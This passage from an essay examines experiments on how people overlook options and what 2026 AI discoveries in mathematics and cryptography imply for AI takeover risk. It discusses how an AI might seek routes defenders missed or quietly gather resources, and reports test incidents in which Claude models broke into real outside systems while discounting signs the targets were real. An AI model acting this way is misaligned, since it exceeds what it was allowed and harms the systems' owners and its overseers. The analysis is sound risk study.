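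The researchers then showed people more majors, which a computer had picked from other people's suggestions. With this help, the juniors and seniors reached 0.57 and the advisers 0.603. Evidently people could recognize likely majors they had failed to recall.

### People who make long lists

A few people did far better than the rest. In Gettys's best example, psychology graduate students suggested ways their department could attract and keep good graduate students. They came up with three or four times as many ideas as undergraduates typically did on other problems, and their ideas were better.

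To find out whether the graduate students did well because they knew the subject, he gave them a problem they had no special knowledge of. They had to think of ways to find housing for a Canadian friend who had no money or credit and could not legally work in the United States. The graduate students thought of an average of 5.0 of the six general approaches on the tree, and undergraduates thought of 3.2. Only four undergraduates did better than the worst graduate student.

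Gettys attributes the difference to divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas from one starting point. He measured it with a test in which people list as many uses as they can for a household object such as a coat hanger. The graduate students scored nearly twice as high as the undergraduates. In an earlier study, scores on this test predicted how well people listed explanations, while general intelligence and academic achievement were only weakly related to how well they did.

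The explanation is plausible but not certain. Graduate students differ from undergraduates in many ways, so any test on which they do better will appear to predict their longer lists. Gettys ruled out age, which had almost no relation to performance on the housing problem, but he could hardly rule out every other difference. Still, the experiment shows that one person can think they have listed nearly every option for a problem when another can easily add more. It also suggests that the ability to make long lists is partly separate from knowing a lot.

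### Why good ideas do not come to mind

Students often had the knowledge they needed but did not think to use it. Only 10% suggested painting the parking spaces closer together, even though they had presumably all squeezed an extra book onto a full shelf.

The researchers tested this by giving hints to students who said they had run out of ideas. Some got a general hint, such as finding more parking without building any, and came up with an average of 1.7 more of the six general approaches. Others got a specific example of the same idea, such as painting the lines closer together, and came up with only 0.5 more. They mostly made small changes to the example.

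Time away from the problem also helped a little. Students who returned after a week thought of 0.9 new approaches on average, and most of their new ideas were variations on old ones. They had not spent the week working on parking, so this doesn't show what a week of extra thought would have done. But it fits the suspicion that a faster mind may add more variations than new approaches unless it also looks at the problem differently.

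An example can also narrow a list. In another experiment, people tried to identify a mystery place that had unusual smells, opened only during business hours and attracted short visits. Those who had heard it might be a bakery went on to suggest pleasant places such as a restaurant or a flower shop, while those who had heard it might be a dump were more likely to suggest a chemical plant or a public restroom. This bias almost disappeared among people who thought of a place that fit the clues for a different reason.

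Gettys found something similar with stories, which is relevant to AI takeover scenarios. Students read about a young man who took over a small-town Ford dealership after his father died. Each then wrote a convincing story in which the business succeeded or failed, because of either his personality or the economy, followed by at least five alternative stories. Students whose first story was about his personality kept returning to it and tended to neglect the economy. But students whose first story ended in failure did not write more failure stories than the others, or rate them as more likely.

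If takeover stories work in the same way, they may affect people's overall estimate of danger less than they affect which causes people think about. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the students had to imagine several other outcomes before they gave their estimates, and someone who reads one story about AI usually doesn't.

### Four lists are better than one conversation

Merging several people's lists fills some of the gaps. In another version of the majors task, an individual's list had a 0.335 probability of containing the right major. The probability was 0.427 for groups of four who talked to one another, and 0.540 for the merged lists of four people who had worked separately. By talking, the groups therefore lost more than half of what they could have gained from having four members.

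In a parking experiment, pairs who talked did not do significantly better than one person working alone. Other pairs sat in separate rooms and saw each other's ideas on a computer, believing that an experimental AI program was trying to help them. These pairs produced 41% more ideas than pairs who worked separately, but most of the extra ideas were minor variations on their partner's suggestions.

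Even the merged lists scored well below 0.906, the score for a perfect list. A panel of four experts on AI risk would presumably leave things out too, especially if they had read the same books and talked with each other before writing anything down.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one laboratory. Gettys mentions that one other team got similar results. He invites researchers who doubt his conclusions to repeat the work, since he and his colleagues might have some of the biases they found in their subjects.

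### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who also worked on the juror experiments, offered an explanation of these errors in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a certain amount of support, *s*(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability that the person gives to A when the alternative is B is

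*P*(A, B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

The person gives A a probability of 50% if it has as much support as B, and 75% if it has three times as much.

The main assumption of Tversky and Koehler's theory is that unpacking a description of an event will raise its support, or at least not lower it. Unpacking means replacing a general description with a list of the event's particular forms. For example, "death from an accident" might become "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident". This is the same event, but the list may remind people of accidents they had not thought of, or make them pay more attention to ones they had. The assumption would explain subadditivity, the finding that people often give a whole event a lower probability than the total they give its parts.

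Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. They told the doctors about a 22-year-old actress who had had pain in the lower right side of her abdomen for 12 hours. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest had a longer list, which also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Each doctor's probabilities had to add up to 100%.

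With the short list, the doctors gave an average of 50% to "none of the above" and 31% to gastroenteritis, which leaves 19% for ectopic pregnancy. With the long list, they gave a total of 69% to the illnesses that "none of the above" had covered, although nothing about the patient had changed.

The formula shows how much support the longer description added:

- Suppose that with the short list the two named illnesses together had 50 units of support. "None of the above" must then have had 50 as well, because 50/(50 + 50) = 50%.
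- If the two named illnesses still had 50 units with the long list, the support *r* for everything else has to satisfy *r*/(*r* + 50) = 69%. This gives *r* ≈ 111, so unpacking more than doubled it.
- Gastroenteritis should then have fallen from 31% to 31/161, or about 19%, and ectopic pregnancy from 19% to about 12%. The doctors actually gave 16% and 15%.

The predictions are roughly right, but no one could have used the theory alone to predict that unpacking would double the support, because the figure of 111 comes from the doctors' own answers.

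It is unlikely that many of the doctors had forgotten appendicitis, which is probably the best-known cause of pain in that part of the body. Naming it may simply have made them take it more seriously. Another of the experiments supports this interpretation. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each for the chance of one outcome:

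| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in the hospital | 14% |
| Leaves the hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen, so the total should have been 100%. The physicians would not have forgotten that a patient might live for five years. They seem to have given too much weight to whichever outcome the question named and too little to the others.

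The error disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, half estimated the same patient's chance of surviving his hospital stay and half estimated his chance of dying during it. The average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. A question about survival leaves no outcome unspecified, because the alternative is obviously death.

Lists also affected people's decisions. The researchers told 148 medical students about a journalist with lupus who had a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as one of many possible causes, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan. When it mentioned sinusitis and four other, more alarming causes, 32% did.

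In this theory, unpacking a description raises its judged probability and lowers that of the alternative, so danger can look larger or smaller depending on which outcome is unpacked. Breaking "AI takes over" into ten routes should make takeover seem more likely, and breaking "AI fails to take over" into ten obstacles should make it seem less likely.

### Where the explanation falls short

People might leave too little room for "all other problems" for several reasons. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three:

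- **Availability:** the missing causes don't come to mind.
- **Ambiguity:** people aren't sure where a cause belongs. When the tree has no branch for the starting system, for example, they may count a bad cable to the starter as a battery problem.
- **Credibility:** people trust whoever drew the tree to have named the important causes.

Russo and Kolzow varied the cover story to make the tree more or less credible, and had people list causes and sort them into branches as separate tasks. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity can add to it. Their findings still support the main explanation for the car study, but some of the students may have thought of a missing cause and put it under the wrong heading.

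The assumption that unpacking never lowers an estimate has held up less well. For *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski gave 162 students in Britain and the United States short descriptions. One was of Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the chance that she hates some types of pets. Others estimated the chance that she hates "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions have the same correct answer.

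Across all the descriptions, the average estimate was 56.2% when the question named no example. Naming a typical example, such as tarantulas, had no clear effect (57.3%), but naming an untypical one, such as horses, lowered the average by almost 12 points, to 44.6%. In another group, students memorized the untypical examples beforehand but did not see them in the question. Their average was 55.0%, so an untypical example lowered the estimate only when it was part of what people were judging.

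Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people already think of a category in terms of its typical members, so naming a typical example adds nothing new. An untypical example seems unlikely, and people may average its probability with that of the rest of the category when they should add the two. The result comes from only seven descriptions, because the researchers dropped an eighth after students rated its supposedly untypical example as the more typical one. But an earlier study found the same effect with causes of death. Students gave "death from a natural cause" a higher probability than "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause".

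Support theory predicts that people's probabilities for two opposite outcomes will add up to exactly 100%, but this doesn't always hold either. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that the probabilities added up to more than 100% in some cases and less in others.

A longer list of AI dangers could therefore backfire. If it adds a plausible attack that people had overlooked, they will probably raise their estimate of the danger. But if it adds something that sounds absurd, such as a tic-tac-toe program that hires someone to punch its opponent, they may lower their estimate, even though an extra possibility can't make the danger less likely.

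### From parking lots to AI

The lists of attacks and defenses made by people who study AI danger are probably less complete than those people think. Nothing in these experiments suggests that experts avoid this problem, or that trying harder would help them. But we can't apply a figure from the parking problem, such as one good idea in ten, to AI.

The researchers could tell what a student had missed only when other people had thought of it, so none of these experiments can measure how many ideas are missing from everyone's lists. Writers on AI risk have been adding to one another's lists for years, so the gap between them and a larger crowd may be smaller than the gap between one student and the rest of the class.

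People could also recognize the missing answers. A student who hadn't thought of trolleys could see at once that better trolleys might help, and the advisers added likely majors to their lists when a computer displayed them. Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner to illustrate his worry that an AI might find an option people would reject even if they saw it. If he is right, merging lists and showing people more examples would help less with AI than they did in Oklahoma.

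In the car study, the missing causes mattered only in proportion to how often they happened, because a car's faults don't depend on which ones its mechanic has forgotten. But an AI might look for exactly the routes that the people defending against it had left out, though most of those would probably not work.

None of these experiments compared people with a searcher more capable than every participant. The graduate students came closest, since they found most of the approaches that undergraduates missed. But the researchers scored them against a tree built from human answers, so the experiments couldn't show how many good ideas a better searcher would have added.

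## What AI has found that experts had not listed

In 2026, AI systems found things that specialists had believed impossible or had looked for in the wrong place, a kind of evidence that the Oklahoma experiments could not provide. Many of the examples come from mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by a model it had not made public.

To judge whether an AI has found something missing from experts' lists, we need to know what the experts had thought possible, because a proof of what everyone already believed adds nothing to those lists. How people could tell that the AI was right also matters.

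### Multiplying in fewer steps

The multiplication method that children learn takes about *n*² steps for two numbers with *n* digits each, because every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Murtagh (2026) writes in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that mathematicians believed for thousands of years that no method was faster, until a 23-year-old found one in 1960. Experts had therefore been badly wrong about multiplication once before, and a person rather than an AI showed it.

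By 2019 the best method for multiplying integers took about *n* log *n* steps, where log *n* is roughly the number of times you can halve *n* before reaching 1, or about 20 when *n* is a million. David Harvey, one of the two people who found that method, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that experts widely believed it to be the best possible. OpenAI's model found a method that takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1 − ε) steps, where ε is 2^−182, or roughly 1.6 × 10^−55. Harvey contrasts this result with most of the others in the release, which "were at least supposed to be true".

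Nobody had proved that multiplication needs *n* log *n* steps, and people may have believed it partly because the formula is neat. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?*, call *n* log *n* pretty enough to be optimal and the new formula too ugly to be. They compare multiplication with finding a short round trip through a set of cities. From 1976 the best fast method guaranteed a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, and some people thought 1.5 was the limit. In 2020 researchers lowered that ratio by 1/10³⁶.

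OpenAI's model also sped up the Fourier transform, which turns a recording into a list of the frequencies in it and is used in every MRI scanner and mobile phone. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about *N* log *N* steps for *N* samples. In October the model very slightly reduced the exponent of the logarithm. On November 24 it halved the exponent, bringing the number of steps to about *N* times the square root of log *N*, and proved that no method of the standard theoretical kind can do better. For a million samples, this reduces the factor multiplying *N* from 20 to roughly 4.5. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) therefore puts the greatest possible speedup at that size at four- to fivefold, before counting the time for operations that the theory ignores, such as moving data.

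In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that any method for computing the Fourier transform needs *N* log *N* steps if it never multiplies by a number larger than one. His theorem is still true, so the new method must multiply by larger numbers somewhere. Likewise, a proof that an AI can't do something is a guarantee only when the proof's assumptions hold.

### Two standard assumptions

Computer scientists also base other results on unproved beliefs about what is impossible. In *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2022) named three main hypotheses in the study of exactly how many steps a problem needs. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent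 below 2. Another concerns all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two places on a map. The hypothesis was that this takes about *n*³ steps for *n* places.

In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. Vassilevska Williams had also co-written the 2022 paper, whose title suggests that she and her co-authors already wanted assumptions that were less likely to be false.

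| Task | Steps that experts thought necessary, or had been unable to beat | New number of steps | Steps saved when *n* is a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | *n* log *n* | *n*(log *n*)^(1 − 2^−182) | about 1 in 10^54 |
| Fourier transform (November) | *n* log *n* | about *n*√(log *n*) | up to 78% |
| 3SUM | *n*² | *n*^1.9992 | 1.1% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | *n*³ | *n*^2.9995 | 0.7% |

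The last column makes the new methods look faster than they are, because it ignores constant factors. A method that takes a trillion times *n*^1.9992 steps is slower than one that takes *n*² steps on any list people could ever store. Even ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method would halve the work only for a list of about 10^376 numbers. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) describes most, but not all, of the new algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they would pay off only at sizes that never arise in practice. The article also lists a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis among AI's recent results. This also disproves the remaining one of the three main hypotheses, which is a stronger version of the same claim.

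Harvey thinks people are wrong to mock the tiny ε. For large enough *n*, the gain is far bigger than all the improvements made between 1971 and 2019, and he calls it "gobsmackingly enormous". The shortest-paths result also applies beyond maps, because Vassilevska Williams and Williams had shown, in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, that either every problem in a whole family has a method with an exponent below 3 or none does. Every problem in that family now has one.

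These cases are good evidence that experts overlook possibilities even in a subject they have studied for decades, but much weaker evidence that those possibilities are useful. An AI looking for a way to hurt people would gain nothing from saving 1% of the steps in 3SUM. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas behind them.

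### An option that did not exist

Experts can also list options that turn out not to exist. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about *n*³ steps by the obvious method. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 people had reached 2.3713. It can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries to write down. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that computer scientists often told him they were extremely confident the lowest possible exponent would turn out to be exactly 2. He was skeptical, because he saw no strong argument for 2 or for anything above it.

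OpenAI's model reached an exponent of 2.25 in October, a far bigger step than any since 1990. In November it proved that no lower exponent is possible. For tables with a million rows, *n*^2.25 is about 32 times *n*², so the *n*² method that many experts hoped for would have been far better than any that exists. Someone relying on those experts would have overestimated what a superhuman mathematician could do.

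Aaronson also mentions a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. The model's answer was the opposite of what most people had expected.

### Checking without understanding

Many of these results come with a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so people can confirm a result even when they can't follow its proof. When Aaronson wrote in October, people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She described the model's central construction as "alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without an AI's help.

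Harvey was one of very few people who knew the earlier multiplication method in full detail, yet after two weeks of hard work he understood only a small fraction of the new paper. A public AI model, Claude Fable, seemed to understand it within minutes. Harvey thought the result plausible but said a Lean proof would make him much more confident. Five days later, Fortnow and Gasarch reported that outside contributors had completed one. The contributors had also raised ε to 2^−14.38, or about 1 in 21,000. A blogger rebuilt the Lean proof of the Fourier result on a home computer in about four hours and confirmed that the checker rejected a deliberately false version.

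This comes close to Yudkowsky's air conditioner, which people wouldn't understand even from a sketch. An important difference is that people who can't follow a proof can still find out that it is correct. The new methods are also less alien than they look. The multiplication result builds directly on Harvey's own, and one of the most celebrated papers in the release describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

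People can overlook what an AI has already found. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the matrix paper also settled a separate question from the 1970s, and that nobody at OpenAI noticed until two outside mathematicians read the proof.

### A weakness that reviewers had missed

Cryptographers imagine attacks for a living, so their lists of possible attacks might be unusually complete. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a way of proving that a message is authentic. Its designers, who included researchers at Leiden University, meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

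In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness that effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Breaking the smallest version took about 2³⁸ steps instead of the expected 2⁶⁴, or about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions are still impractical to break, and nobody was using HAWK yet.

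Experts had partly anticipated the weakness. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain mathematical feature would weaken a scheme of this kind, but had left open whether HAWK had that feature in a usable form. People working without AI also find unexpected weaknesses late. In an earlier competition, a candidate called SIKE turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

Anthropic's other main result that month reveals more about the AI's own list of options. A researcher asked the same model to improve on known attacks against a weakened form of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. At first the model would not really try. It said that improvement was impossible, and after its early runs it wrote that "there's nothing easy to find". It had apparently absorbed the field's opinion of AES as well as its knowledge. The researcher kept urging it to look for something new,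 and within about a week it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. The attack is still completely impractical and does not work on the full cipher.

Anyone could check the HAWK result by running it, but the AES attack is far too slow to run. Two researchers therefore spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was right.

### The joke that nobody could find

In the curve-seed case, everyone had been searching in the same place. A widely used US standard for digital signatures relies on mathematical curves generated from numbers called seeds. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them, and the government adopted the standard in 2000. Some people suspected the agency had picked seeds that gave it a secret way in.

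The best lead was a recollection by Jerry Solinas, a longtime agency employee, who believed the seeds came from a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He died in 2023 without remembering the exact words. Later that year Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a reward for finding them. The security writer Schneier described the challenge as password cracking in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The podcast Security Cryptography Whatever (2023) likewise anticipated someone finding "an intelligible English string".

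According to Faridi's *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026), an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude in October 2026 where the seeds came from, without mentioning the joke. In under half an hour, the model worked out that they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, not from a sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "just timestamps".

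Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. He still can't explain why the agency published only about half of the seeds that would have qualified.

A clock and a random number generator are very ordinary sources of random-looking numbers, and every searcher knew they existed. But one vivid story seems to have narrowed their search, much as the word "bakery" narrowed people's guesses in Gettys's experiment. Leaving the story out of the question may have helped Claude, but nobody has reported asking the same model with the story included, so we can't tell how much.

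In this case, the missing possibility made the world look safer. The only trick that critics had described would have needed about 10²¹ options, and Valsorda calculates that the agency would have had barely a billion, even if it had been free to choose the starting time.

### An open connection

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in the summer of 2026 in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to the company's September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

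The connection was an ordinary one that was already open, so the models did not have to invent a way out. The testers had planned for a simulated network and had not allowed for a real one. The models made much the same mistake by relying on the story they had been given and discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

People had also imagined the dramatic possibility of AI systems getting out. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have named AI agents "breaking out of containment" as a sign that it was time to panic. The testers missed a computer setting, an oversight as dull as the cables at Browns Ferry. The incidents are therefore better evidence that testers overlook dull possibilities than that AI systems are clever at finding hidden ones.

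### What superhuman chess looks like

Chess programs have been better than every human player for many years, and they have found surprisingly little that people had missed. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game in under a day without seeing any human games, and it then chose openings that people had played for hundreds of years. Its play suggested some changes, such as pushing the pawns at the edge of the board more often and worrying less about sacrificing a pawn. But it didn't find an opening that always wins or an attack that nobody can defend against. Experts can usually explain why its moves are reasonable, if not why they are best. It also lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish, another program.

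Chess also gives a rough idea of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources. Players' ratings are on a scale where a lead of *d* points should earn the stronger player a share of the points equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

AlphaZero's rating is about 3,500, and a typical grandmaster's is about 2,500. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess programs, estimates that a pawn is worth around 200 rating points. By the usual count, a knight is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

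| AlphaZero starts without | Effective rating | Expected share of points against a grandmaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,500 | 99.7% |
| A pawn | 3,300 | 99% |
| A knight | 2,900 | 91% |
| A rook | 2,500 | 50% |
| A queen | 1,700 | 1% |

These figures come from arithmetic, and real games could differ a good deal. A weaker player makes poorer use of an extra piece, so the table may underrate the program. The existing match results are for smaller handicaps. In 2016 the program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a head start in each, such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one game and drew the other three. It seems safe to say that superhuman skill can overcome a small material disadvantage but not a large enough one.

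An AI in conflict with humanity might start with very little, so the bottom of the table is relevant. But an AI might gather resources quietly for years before any conflict began, whereas a chess program can't earn extra pieces by working for its opponent or persuade its opponent's pieces to change sides.

Chess may also be too simple to be a good guide. A perfect tic-tac-toe player does nothing that people don't already understand, and a superhuman chess program does only a few things they don't. In go, which offers far more possible moves, programs have surprised professionals more and changed how they open the game. If the pattern continues, an AI would find even more that is strange to us in most real-world problems, which are more complex than go. But the pattern is based on only three board games, all with fixed rules and perfect information.

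### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that inferring from the mathematical results that AI must also be far above us in strategy assumes a single scale on which we can rank every mind. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Turning that into one number would require deciding how much each goal and environment counts, and they see no non-arbitrary way to do so. One reasonable formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while another about as reasonable might give it a very different score.

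Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that people also have an odd mixture of abilities. We learn languages easily but read slowly, and we can't hold a hundred digits in mind. We don't notice how uneven we are because other people are uneven in the same ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", meaning that it will be superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and will sometimes combine brilliant insights with errors that few people would make.

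The 2026 results fit this description well. One model settled a question that specialists had failed to answer for decades, but Moshkovitz found the papers full of irrelevant citations and gaps. Another found a flaw in a cryptographic scheme, though it had earlier insisted, on a different problem, that there was nothing to find.

The argument weakens both alarming and comforting inferences. We can't conclude from a proof about Fourier transforms that a system could outwit a government. We also can't conclude from a system's silly mistakes that it is harmless, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that seem obvious.

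Their argument has a limit, however, because the lack of a single scale would not protect people from a system that was better than them at every task that mattered. Such a system would come out ahead however anyone weighted the tasks. A dangerous system might need only the abilities that its plan required, and a score in mathematics does not show which abilities those are.

### The searches that failed

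Anyone who judges AI by these discoveries is also relying only on the examples they can see. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and released the 372 on which it claimed results, about 9%. Of these, OpenAI counted 63% as fully solved (roughly 234 problems, or 6% of all those posed) and another 27% as solved in special cases. By October 10, the company had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

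The model fully solved 6% of a long list of problems that nobody had solved before, which is a remarkable achievement. It did not fully solve the other 94%, and papers and headlines don't cover these failures. Results on some individual problems improved later, and several of the most famous came in November.

Anthropic mentions some further attacks in cryptography, including gains of less than tenfold against three other systems, but doesn't say how many systems its models studied without finding anything. We therefore can't tell whether HAWK was one success in five attempts or one in fifty.

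Discussions like this one also give the most attention to the cases that contradicted experts, although those cases were a minority. Aaronson says that nobody seriously doubted one of the most important October results, about whether randomness helps computers that have very little memory. The multiplication and matrix results are therefore a biased sample for judging what experts fail to imagine.

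Selection also hides some successes, because companies have reasons not to publish a discovery that would help attackers. Aaronson is "virtually certain", based on several sources he trusts, that AI laboratories are holding back important results in cryptography, though he is much less confident about what they are. The public record could therefore exaggerate how often AI searches succeed while leaving out some of the successes that matter most for safety.

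### Plans that nobody can test first

Nearly all the discoveries come from fields where an AI can test ideas quickly. It can run a program, try an attack on a copy of the system, or give a proof to a checker, so it can go through thousands of bad ideas to find a good one. An AI planning to seize power could not test its plan before carrying it out.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible plans, exactly one of which would succeed. It has a 90% chance of approving the good plan and a 5% chance of approving each bad one. It will approve about 50 bad plans, so any plan it approves has less than a 2% chance of being the good one. A mathematician with the same judgment about proofs can run the approved ones through a proof checker, which almost never accepts a bad proof, and discard the 50 or so that fail.

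The AI wouldn't need a perfect test. If it had three tests with these error rates, and their mistakes were unrelated, a plan that passed all three would have about an 85% chance of being the good one. But if the tests were simulations built on the same wrong belief about how people behave, they might all make the same mistake, and passing the second and third would then add little.

In the 2026 cases, AI systems also judged possibilities before checking them. On AES, the model declared the task hopeless and then succeeded. On HAWK, two copies of the model investigated the idea that led to the attack, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. In the test incidents, the models dismissed signs that their targets were real. Experiments corrected the first two errors, but the third went uncorrected while the models' actions undermined their testers' assumptions about what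 was safe.

These examples show that success at mathematical discovery comes partly from testing, so it tells us less about plans for which no test exists. They don't show that a more capable system would judge untested plans badly. The difference is also one of degree, since an AI could still test some parts of a large plan separately. Hacking is among the easiest parts to test, and the real-world incidents of 2026 all involved hacking.

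## What measurements show about speed and planning

AI research is the best-measured case in which fast machine thinking depends on a slow step in the real world. An AI system can propose an idea and write the code for it in minutes, but testing the idea usually means training a model, which takes scarce chips and hours or weeks. AI helpers should speed up the field a great deal if thinking is the main limit on progress, but hardly at all if these experiments are.

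### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, chips, headcount and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale.

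| Analysis | Rate of improvement since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it is very unsure and thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

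Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most here. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern in public data. The three measures that had sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers.

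Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If only labor grows, it has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the speed of progress. But a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy them more chips, and doubling both labor and chips doubles the speed of progress. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the speed-up falls below half once the extra chips are accounted for. His way of counting is better for judging what thought alone can do, though AI could still be credited with making the extra chips worth buying.

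It also weakens an argument in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Davidson says that a doubling of speed from extra labor rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, which he has seen economists endorse. The doubling rules out less if the supply of chips for experiments also grew. Davidson thinks it was always more plausible that a shortage of computing power would start to matter later.

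Unlike Amdahl's law, Greenblatt's formula sets no ceiling on the gain from faster thought. Taken literally, it implies that 1,000 times as much research labor would make progress 45 times as fast with no extra chips. That could happen only if better thinking can replace a large share of the experiments.

### No speed-up at Google, then a major factor

Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

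We would expect this if writing code was never the slow step. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so AI had not freed them from the work even where it wrote most of the lines.

Six weeks later the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

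Both statements may be true. AI could do a lot of the work while the overall pace stays the same, for instance if each improvement has become harder to find. The pace may also have changed in six weeks. But the October report deserves more weight until Google publishes newer figures, because it compared measurements over time, while the interview gave the opinion of someone with a reason to present his lab's methods as a success.

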